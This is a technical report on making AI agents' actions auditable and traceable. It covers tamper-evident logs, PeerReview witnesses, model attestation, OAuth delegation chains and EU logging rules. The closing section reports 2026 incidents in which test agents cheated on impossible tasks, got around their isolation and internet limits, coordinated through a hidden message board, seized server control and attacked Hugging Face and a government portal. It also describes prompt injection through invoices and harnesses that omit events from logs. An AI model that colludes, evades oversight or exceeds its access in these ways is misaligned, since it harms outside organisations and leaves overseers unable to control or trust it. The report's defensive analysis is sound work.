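In a hash chain, each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash:

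$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, and $h_0$ is a fixed public starting value. Suppose the expense system logs three events:

- $e_1$: the reading agent reports a claim for £400.
- $e_2$: an agent changes the supplier's bank details.
- $e_3$: the payment agent pays £400.

A fraudster deletes $e_2$ to hide the new bank details. A checker then finds $e_3$ directly after $e_1$ and computes $H(h_1 \,\|\, e_3)$. The stored $h_3$ is $H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3)$, so the two don't match, and the checker knows that someone has changed the log.

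But the hash function is public, so if the fraudster controls the whole log, he can replace $h_3$ with $H(h_1 \,\|\, e_3)$ and leave a two-entry chain that passes every check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the remaining chain is already valid.

Both tricks fail if someone keeps a copy of the original $h_3$ where the fraudster can't change it. Storing the latest hash elsewhere is called anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, lets operators copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage that doesn't allow deletions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically writes it to a blockchain. A fraudster can still rewrite anything added since the last anchor, so a company that anchors once an hour could lose up to an hour of reliable evidence.

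A permanent log can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by encrypting the sensitive content and hashing only a digest of it, together with the decision. The operator can later erase the content without breaking the chain, and the erasure is logged as a new entry. An auditor can still prove that the system allowed a payment, but can no longer read the invoice behind it.

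### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signing $h_3$ commits the signer to all three entries, because $h_3$ depends on them. If the signer later signs a different third hash, an auditor can show both signatures to a court or a business partner.

If an agent signs its own log, an attacker who takes over the agent can sign false entries, just as a compromised approver can sign false approvals. In *aiAuthZ*, the machine that runs the agent therefore holds no keys.

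An attacker may still break into the log server. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine computes each new key by hashing the old one, $k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$, and then destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds only $k_{101}$. Because reversing the hash function is impractical, he cannot recover the earlier keys and forge the first hundred entries. He could delete everything after entry 89, but he could not write a convincing replacement for entry 90. He can also forge every entry from 101 onwards.

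In this design, a trusted machine keeps the first key to check the log. Because it could also derive every later key and forge entries, its checks alone may not settle a dispute between two companies. Signature schemes with a changing private key and a fixed public key avoid this problem by letting outsiders check entries without being able to write them.

### Proving that one entry is among a million

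Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To show that the first of a million entries belongs to the chain, the log's keeper has to supply all the later entries, or their hashes, so that the checker can recompute the last hash.

A Merkle tree is much quicker. The keeper hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, the root is

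$$r = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big),$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the hashes of the entries. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$. The checker hashes the entry to get $c$, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, 20 hashes are enough for a million entries, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

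With a Merkle proof, a company can show a supplier the record of an agent's payment without disclosing the rest of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* names ProofTrail as a system that produces Merkle proofs for receipts of tool calls.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses hash trees to build logs that people can check without trusting the keeper. The keeper can prove with a few hashes that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the certificates that identify websites. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, so a bank can search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in its name.

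A dishonest keeper can still maintain two trees, one for the auditor and one for the customer. Each tree passes its own checks, so the auditor and the customer can detect the deception only by comparing roots. Tamper-evident logs therefore need witnesses, outside parties who collect and compare the roots.

### PeerReview

The fullest design of this kind, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), is older than language-model agents. It is a system for networks of computers that belong to different organisations and may not trust each other. Each computer, or node, has its own signing key, keeps a log of its messages, inputs and outputs, and has other nodes as witnesses.

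Before a node sends a message, it logs the message and attaches a signed hash of its log. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log, so each side has evidence that the other recorded the exchange. If either node later deletes the entry, its log will no longer match the hash it signed. Neither node can invent an incoming message, because the entry would need the sender's signature.

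A node might keep two logs. In the paper's example, a server has ten units of a resource and grants eight to one client and five to another. If it keeps a separate log for each client, each log looks correct on its own. To detect this, the clients forward the signed hashes they receive to the server's witnesses. The witnesses then demand a single log that contains all of these hashes, which the server can't produce. The same check would expose an approving agent with a £10,000 budget that promises £8,000 to one agent and £5,000 to another.

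The witnesses also check whether the node behaved correctly. They start a reference copy of its program from a saved state, feed it the logged inputs and compare the copy's outputs with the logged ones. Any difference proves a fault, and every other node can verify the proof using the signed log.

A node that fails to answer may be dishonest or just have a slow connection. PeerReview therefore distinguishes exposed nodes, which others can prove misbehaved, from suspected nodes, which haven't answered a challenge. A suspected node can clear itself by answering, but until it does, the others can refuse to deal with it.

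The system gives two guarantees:

- Completeness: if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, then every correct node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, the faulty node or one of its accomplices. Every correct node also eventually suspects a node that never acknowledges a message.
- Accuracy: no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

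The behavioural monitors described earlier can accuse an honest agent by mistake. PeerReview's second guarantee rules this out, because each accusation comes with evidence that the accused could not have produced by following its program. Such evidence is valuable when the accused is another company's agent.

#### How many witnesses does a node need?

Completeness requires at least one correct party among each node and its witnesses. If up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, a node needs 100 witnesses to be certain of this. Haeberlen and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if the operator accepts a small risk. Let $\varphi$ be the share of faulty nodes, $N$ the number of nodes, and $P_f$ the accepted chance that some node has only faulty witnesses. The number of witnesses is then

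$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil.$$

For 1,000 nodes, 10% of them faulty, and a one-in-a-million risk, each node needs nine witnesses. With too few correct witnesses, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still does not flag correct nodes as faulty.

The calculation assumes that faults are spread roughly at random over the witnesses. Nine witnesses that run on the same compromised language model would fail together, like the approvers in the previous section. PeerReview's witnesses replay ordinary software, which an attacker cannot redirect with a sentence in an invoice, and witnesses in agent systems should do the same.

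#### What it cost and what it missed

In one test, three faulty nodes in an e-mail network tried to censor a stored item by claiming that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers, and the network restored the item from its archive. The costs were moderate on the hardware of the time:

- An empty request to a file server took 1.6 milliseconds instead of 0.08, mainly because of the signatures.
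- With two witnesses per server, the servers handled about a third as many requests, although they could postpone the audits to quiet periods.
- With five witnesses per node, network traffic in the e-mail system rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

PeerReview detects a fault only after the fault has affected a correct node so, according to its paper, accountability is not enough where harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. PeerReview also can't check what a node reports about the outside world. A faulty weather station can describe a light breeze as a gale, and an agent reading a receipt can report a false total.

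PeerReview checks behaviour against a program, so it does not detect harmful actions that the program's rules allow. This limits its use against the human attacks described in the previous section. In a delegation loop, even a perfect replay would only confirm that every agent followed its rules, though an investigator could still use the signed logs to trace the request from agent to agent.

### Why replay is difficult with language models

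Replay works only if a program is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise, a correct node's log could differ from the replay, and PeerReview could no longer guarantee against false accusations. Haeberlen and colleagues removed the sources of randomness they found, for example by logging the seed of a random-number generator and the time of each event. One file system needed a 467-line patch.

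A language model normally picks each word partly at random. An operator can record the seed or always choose the most likely word, but two runs can still differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. In standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. The order inside a model can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too.

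The witness also needs the version of the model that made the disputed payment. If the model is commercial, only the developer and its hosting partners have the weights, and the developer may have withdrawn that version.

A witness can still replay part of an agent. PeerReview lets designers choose which parts of a node to check, so they could log the model's replies as inputs and have the witness replay only the ordinary program around them. This would show whether the program enforced the £500 payment limit and passed on exactly the tool call the model requested. But the model's reply is then an input like the weather report, and the witness cannot tell whether the model really produced it.

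Verifiable inference tries to close this gap by giving evidence that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. There are three main approaches:

- Approximate replay: a checker with the same weights runs the input again and accepts small numerical differences. This is fairly cheap, but someone has to set the tolerance, and an attacker may be able to stay within it.
- Cryptographic proof: the operator produces a mathematical proof of the whole calculation, which others can check without seeing the weights. Producing it takes far more computation than running the model, so it is better suited to a few disputed or high-value decisions than to every step.
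- Trusted hardware: a protected part of a chip runs the model and signs the result. This adds less computation, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

With any of these methods, a developer could no longer blame a harmful reply on someone who had swapped the model, but none shows that the reply was sensible. If the reading agent obeys hidden instructions in an invoice, the proof will still be valid, because the model did produce that answer from that input.

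### Does attestation for language models exist?

OWASP's entry for rogue agents (T13) says that cryptographic attestation mechanisms for language models do not yet exist, and recommends controlled hosting, regular adversarial testing, and monitoring of inputs and outputs instead. Whether that is true depends on what the attestation is meant to cover.

Attestation of ordinary software is well established. A chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote checker then compares the hash with the expected one. In 2007, Haeberlen and colleagues described such platforms as a way to detect modified software that requires special hardware, a trusted operating system and a certification infrastructure.

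Much of the software companies use to identify their servers doesn't verify which model an agent is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE, a common standard for identifying software in data centres, attests which machine or container is running but not which model weights. An operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. Some proposals put a hash of the model in the agent's identity document, but this shows only which model somebody declared. Ramil and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's behaviour over time with that of the declared model. They exclude trusted hardware from their design so that it works on as many machines as possible.

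With trusted hardware, the protected software can hash the model's weights before loading them and include the hash in the signed report. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported protected computation since the H100, so the model no longer has to run on a CPU. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a protected environment, so that an outsider could verify which model produced the scores.

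OWASP's statement is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can attest a language model, but more defensible as a warning that a company can't simply switch on attestation for a whole agent. Besides the model, an agent includes its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, several of which change while it runs. The worm in *AgentWorm* sat in a configuration file and left the model untouched, so attesting only the weights would not have detected it. Attesting the configuration as well would have caught that change, but an agent's memory is meant to change, so there is no expected hash to compare it with.

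*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines what it would take to verify that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. The record of each run would have to identify the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. The documentation needed for this comparison is incomplete. NIST's draft documentation templates of July 2026 cover only datasets and models, and leave whole systems to future work.

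### What audit logs for agents cost

Several recent projects use hash chains for records of agents' actions. An Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, defines a common format with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder* distinguishes these approaches from ordinary agent-monitoring tools, which are designed for a cooperative operator. The measured overheads are small, although the measurements cover different things.

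| Measurement | Time per event | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | 0.022 ms | Hash-chained recording |
| Log cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | about 0.048 ms (median) | Hash-chained action log |
| Ge, buffered | under 0.01 ms | Handing the entry over for later writing |
| Ge, durable | 4.1 ms (median) | Forcing the entry onto the disk |
| Ge, durable, full system | 16.5 ms (median) | The same, with other writes going on |

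Recording an event with *AuditWeave* (2026) is 93 times slower than adding an entry to a simple list, but one processor core can still record about 44,600 events a second. A call to a language model takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, or more, so the delay from hashing would not be noticeable.

Waiting for the disk takes much longer than hashing. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) compared durable writing, which waits for the disk, with buffered writing, which doesn't. With buffering, the latest entries can be lost in a crash, or when an attacker stops the program straight after a fraudulent payment. A sensible compromise is to wait for the disk before payments and deletions, and to buffer the entries for other actions. Even the slowest time it measured was under 2% of the roughly 980 milliseconds that Ge's complete system took per tool call. Most of that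 time went on a language model that judged whether the call fitted the task.

Ge's prototype wrote to a local file, so these times do not include sending a hash to an outside party. For real use, Ge suggests storage that prevents anyone from overwriting entries. Ge also analysed the March 2026 version of OpenClaw, the agent framework that *AgentWorm* attacked. That version kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

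Storage is a larger expense at scale. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a size of 512 bytes per event. At that size, a run with a thousand events would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte of new storage daily. This excludes the full inputs to the model, which investigators often need to find the faulty step. An operator can keep those inputs in a separate store and put only their hashes in the log, but investigators can't recover an input from its hash if the operator deletes the text.

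### Who writes the record?

The methods described so far protect entries after someone has written them. In most agent systems, the writer is the harness, the program that calls the model and runs its tools. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. An auditor who receives such a record has only what the harness wrote as evidence of what happened.

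The study had five harnesses carry out fourteen tasks, then gave the records to language models from three companies and to a panel of people. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but they were much worse at noticing that the record itself was false. The best reader found only half of the alterations the researchers had made, and the two readers best at naming faults could not tell what a harness had left out.

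The researchers then added a second log, kept by the sandbox in which the agent ran, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. A checker compared the two logs to find events that the harness had omitted (present only in the sandbox's log) or invented (present only in its own). According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of 28 omissions and inventions, while the sandbox's log flagged all 28. The hash chain would do no better in a larger test, because a harness that leaves out an event before hashing still produces a valid chain. The result for the sandbox's log depends on the faults being in traffic that the sandbox could see.

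Zhao proves the point with two imagined histories. In the first, an agent sends two e-mails, both with permission, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and hashes, so no method that reads only the agent's log can distinguish the histories or justifiably confirm that every e-mail had permission. Giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash doesn't help, because the hash is the same in both.

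Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, because one e-mail that demonstrably went out without permission is enough, even if other records are missing. An honest audit can therefore find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a signed log with a valid chain shows three e-mails from an agent, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the case as undecidable until another record shows who sent the fourth e-mail.

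Zhao's proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. In the expense system, the bank's statement comes close to meeting this assumption for payments. The company should compare it with the agent's log to find payments that the agent did not log and logged payments that never happened. For e-mails, it could use the gateway's records, provided that the agent has no other way to send them. Some actions leave no second record by default. If an agent reads a confidential file and changes nothing, only the file server could have recorded it, and only if someone had turned on that logging.

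A second writer also does not ensure that messages are true. If the reading agent reports "supplier verified" without having checked, the sandbox's ledger will correctly show that the agent sent that message, even though the claim is false.

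## How is an agent's action tied to a responsible person?

To tie an action to a person, a company needs a separate identity and a named owner for each agent, and a signed record of who delegated the task and on what terms. Existing standards cover most of this inside one company. They work less well along a chain of agents or between companies, and even a complete record isn't enough to determine who is liable.

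### Shared accounts and borrowed tokens

Companies often run automated software under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If the reading, policy-checking and payment agents all use an account called "expenses-bot", the payment log shows only that expenses-bot paid £400. Any of the three agents could have made the payment, and so could an administrator who knows the password.

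An employee, say Alice, may instead lend an agent her own password or access token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common way of giving agents access. The log then contains Alice's name whether she or the agent made the payment. Even without sharing a password or token, Alice can cause the same problem by running an agent on her own computer under her user account.

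An API key, a code that a program sends to a service to gain access, is also poor evidence of who acted. It shows only that the caller has the key, which someone else may have copied. NIST warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

| Arrangement | Name in the payment log | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | expenses-bot | Which agent acted, and for whom |
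| Borrowed user token | Alice | Whether Alice or an agent acted |
| Separate agent identity | payment-agent | For whom the agent acted |
| Separate identity and delegation token | payment-agent, for Alice | Whether Alice wanted this payment |

### Identity, ownership and expiry

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the user or system operating it. An article in Infosecurity Magazine adds a named owner, a record of who approved the agent, and a list of the credentials it uses.

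An agent's owner and the person who delegates a task to it are often different people. Alice asks the system to pay her claim, but a finance manager may own the payment agent and decide how much it can spend. An investigation would lead to Alice if she submitted a false receipt, but to the manager if the agent had a £50,000 limit when it needed £500. The company therefore has to record both names and keep old entries in its register of owners, because the manager may have changed jobs by the time anyone investigates.

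Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. An attacker can use a stolen 90-day token for up to 90 days, while a five-minute token soon becomes useless. Expiry doesn't help much if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens. Another protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key that the agent uses to sign each request, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

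A useful delegation also states the task, its limits and when it ends, for example "pay claim 1017, up to £400, before 12:05". In most company systems, Alice logs in and a server then signs the delegation token for her. If she later denies the request, the company has to show that the login was hers.

Asking Alice to approve each step may provide weaker evidence than it seems to. NIST warns that frequent requests can teach users to click "allow" without reading, and if Alice does this, her approval shows little about what she understood. Agents can also ask users for more information during a task, and if a user replies with her password, the agent can use it to impersonate her.

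### One chain through two agents

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. One of its extensions, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another as work passes between services. In the expense system, a chain from Alice through two agents could work as follows:

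1. Alice logs in and approves the payment. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the orchestrator a token with Alice as the subject and the orchestrator as the current actor.
2. The orchestrator sends the task and the token to the payment agent.
3. The payment agent sends the server this token together with a second one that proves its own identity, and asks for a token that the payment service will accept.
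4. The server checks both tokens and issues the new one, which the payment agent presents to the payment service.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "expense-payment", "claim": "1017", "limit": "GBP 400" }
  ],
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
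  }
}
```

"sub" is the person the agents act for, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time (12:05 UTC on 7 October 2026), given in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before it. The spending limit comes from a separate OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests.

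Without the second token in step 3, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which makes the payment agent indistinguishable from Alice to the payment service. A company can therefore use Token Exchange and still have logs that contain only Alice's name.

#### What may a service do with the earlier names?

RFC 8693 requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, whose names are nested further in, are "informational only".

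The payment service may therefore refuse the request because the token has expired, because Alice has no right to claim expenses, or because it doesn't accept the payment agent. It must not refuse because the orchestrator appears in the history, even if the security team already knows that an attacker controls it. An investigator can still use the orchestrator's name afterwards, since the rule covers only access decisions.

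The company can block the orchestrator one step earlier. When the payment agent requests its new token, the token it submits still names the orchestrator as the current actor, so the authorisation server may reject the exchange. This doesn't affect tokens the server has already issued. An exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, and the standard lets implementers decide whether cancelling one cancels the other. In this example, the short expiry limits the problem to a few minutes.

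The history is also only as reliable as the server that writes it, because the agents don't sign their own steps. The standard doesn't require the two tokens in an exchange to come from the same task, so a compromised agent that handles claims for both Alice and Bob could present Alice's token while working on Bob's claim, and the resulting chain would look normal.

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate a chain over successive exchanges, for which RFC 8693 has no common rules. The six differ partly in how much of the chain a service can see. A related draft published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use MCP and A2A, and defines when a service may treat the nested names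 as authoritative. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format that also marks each actor's entity type. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so a company can't assume that its suppliers' products will support these proposals.

### From agent IDs to a decentralised identity

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has a registration. Someone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up its safety certifications, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident. They thought IDs would be most useful for systems that can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people.

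An agent's ID doesn't by itself show who sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds that link by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. The design has one token for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token that connects the two and limits what the agent may do. The paper also suggests translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and auditors can check.

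Both designs suit settings where recognised companies issue the IDs. In their October 2026 paper, Ramil and colleagues consider agents, such as blockchain trading bots, in open networks with no trusted company as an intermediary. They define repudiation as a human owner's refusal to take responsibility for an agent's actions. This definition is narrower than OWASP's T8 but useful, because an owner can disown an agent even when the log of its actions is flawless.

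One proposed remedy is for the agent's owner to sign an ownership statement with a private key and record it on a blockchain, where she can't quietly delete it. A separate signed delegation gives the agent a specific permission with a start time and an end time. Two further layers describe the agent's model and its usual behaviour, and a fourth gives the agent its own cryptographic key.

Ramil and colleagues present a formal model with proofs, a proposed architecture and one worked example. They didn't build a prototype or measure anything, so the figures in the example are only illustrations. In the example, Alice owns a trading bot that normally responds in 200 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the increase of 80 exceeds the permitted deviation of 45, and the system warns her that someone may have swapped the model. The proof that the system detects a swap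 assumes that the new model changes some monitored measure by more than the permitted amount, so a replacement that steals money but responds at the normal speed might go undetected.

Alice then cancels the bot's permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting. Large trades have to wait 64 blocks on the blockchain, about 13 minutes, and a cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final. She cancels five blocks after the bot submits the trade, so the cancellation is final at block 25 and the trade fails. With these numbers, she has 44 blocks, just under nine minutes, to cancel after the trade is submitted, which is enough time for software but not for an owner who is asleep.

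The model's largest omission for multi-agent systems is that it lets authority pass only from a person to an agent. It cannot represent the orchestrator delegating to the payment agent, which RFC 8693 can at least record. Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that proving who is liable doesn't make that person pay, beyond any money locked up in advance. Getting payment is harder if the owner uses a pseudonym, because the signature then identifies a key that someone still has to connect to a person. An owner could also claim that a thief used her key.

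### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, started its agent identity project with the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, excluding those from untrusted outside sources.

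On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate an agent's permissions from its plans, so that a prompt injection that changes the plan doesn't also widen the permissions. They cover consumer uses as well as companies.

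Tying an agent's action to a person is harder in consumer uses, because a shop can't control how a customer's agent identifies itself. If the customer has shared her password with the agent, the shop may not notice that it is dealing with one. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage.

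NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practical guide, but in mid-November 2026 the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed a draft project description as a future step. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI. For now, companies have principles and existing protocols, but no tested NIST design.

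### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
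- Article 26 places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation using the system, for logs under its control.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

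The three articles don't mention agents, so the duties depend on what a system is for, not how many agents it contains. A bank that uses five agents to assess loan applications would have to keep logs, because the agents together form a system for assessing creditworthiness. The expense system would probably fall outside the rules unless the company also used it to evaluate its employees.

The law gives less guidance when the agents come from different companies. Each company must keep only the logs it controls, and none of the three articles requires a shared identifier that would let an investigator match one company's entries with another's. Article 25 does require the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with most of its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs, and the provider could use such an agreement to demand records that can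 be matched with its own. But an independent agent that only sends the system a message may not count as a component, in which case this requirement would not cover it.

Article 12 also doesn't generally require a log to show who delegated a task, or to be tamper-evident. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the people who verified the result. A bank could therefore comply with the logging duty and still be unable to show on whose authority an agent acted.

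### Does the word "rogue" shift the blame?

Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, argues in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* that the word gives companies a convenient scapegoat. He says an agent has no malice or free will and is almost always pursuing the objective its developers set, but in a way they failed to anticipate. In his view, talk of rebellion distracts companies from restricting agents' permissions and regulators from enforcing liability.

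Montel holds the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and any limits it promised, and the deployer responsible for the permissions and access it gave the agent. If a company gives an agent full write access to a production database, for example, he holds that company liable for the damage. This is his view, and courts in different countries may divide responsibility differently. Tenable sells security products, so it has an interest in companies treating these incidents as failures of security engineering.

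The objection is fair when a company says only that its agent "went rogue" and offers no further account. But throughout this subject, "rogue" describes behaviour: the agent acted outside its authority. Similarly, calling a lorry "runaway" doesn't mean that the haulage company has nothing to answer for. Establishing that an agent exceeded its authority also helps to assign blame, because someone has to say what that authority was and who set it.

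Montel's explanation suits an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut during a test, but not a payment agent that an outsider hijacked with a poisoned invoice. Much of the blame in the second case belongs to the outsider, whom Montel overlooks when he states that responsibility rests entirely with human operators.

Dropping the word would therefore gain little. Incident reports would do better to keep it and add the facts it can hide: which permission the agent exceeded or misused, who granted its access, and who owned the agent at the time.

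### Privacy and anonymity

The records that make an agent traceable also reveal a lot about the person it works for. If Alice's personal agent showed the same ID to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a dating site, the three could combine their logs and learn things about her that none of them knew alone. At work, a full record of her agents' inputs would let her employer study her working day in detail.

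RFC 8693 tells organisations to include only the necessary data in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. The payment service needs confirmation that an authorised employee approved the claim, but it may not need her name. The company's authorisation server can store the link between the pseudonym and Alice, and disclose it in a dispute. Using a different pseudonym for each service also makes it harder to combine their logs.

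The drawback is that an investigator then depends on the company that keeps the link between the pseudonym and the person. If that company refuses to cooperate, goes out of business or deletes its records, the investigator can trace the action only to a pseudonym. Some of the profiles from Prasad and colleagues allow earlier agents to be hidden from a service, which creates a similar dependence.

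To prove that an agent behaves as declared, its owner may have to publish measures such as its response times. Ramil and colleagues note that competitors could use these measures to work out a trading strategy. They suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the measures stay within the permitted range without publishing them, but leave this to future work.

The case for traceability is strongest where an agent can harm somebody else, such as by making payments, changing records or messaging strangers, and it is weak where the agent only reads public web pages. People can now read a newspaper or look up an illness without proving who they are, and they would lose this if websites demanded an ID from every agent reading for them. The benefit would be small, since an attacker could use a stolen token or an agent that imitates an ordinary browser. A website could instead let unidentified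 agents read at a limited speed, and ask for a traceable delegation only when an agent tries to buy something or change an account.

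## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about tracing and containment?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out within three days without knowing whose they were. It took another week to trace them to OpenAI, which kept running the same test in the meantime. In June, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal, but the government didn't find out until September. Records of both intrusions existed all along. The delays arose because nobody had searched the records, or because people who knew of a problem did not stop or report it.

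### How isolated agents became a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied their software packages.

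METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

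These agents fit OWASP's T13 poorly because nobody had planted or hijacked them, but they were rogue in the broader sense that ASI10 covers. The harm still spread from agent to agent. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

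This delegation chain started with an agent that had no authority to pass on, whereas such chains normally start with a person who does. A perfect record of who assigned each task would therefore have led investigators to that agent first, and only then to the people running the test.

OpenAI had also designed the test for single agents. An analyst answering OWASP's questions would probably have said that the agents did not interact, and skipped the threats that depend on several agents. A safer question would be whether an agent can reach anything that another agent can write to.

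### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before anyone outside the company was affected. The dates below are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network |
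| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator control of the server and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
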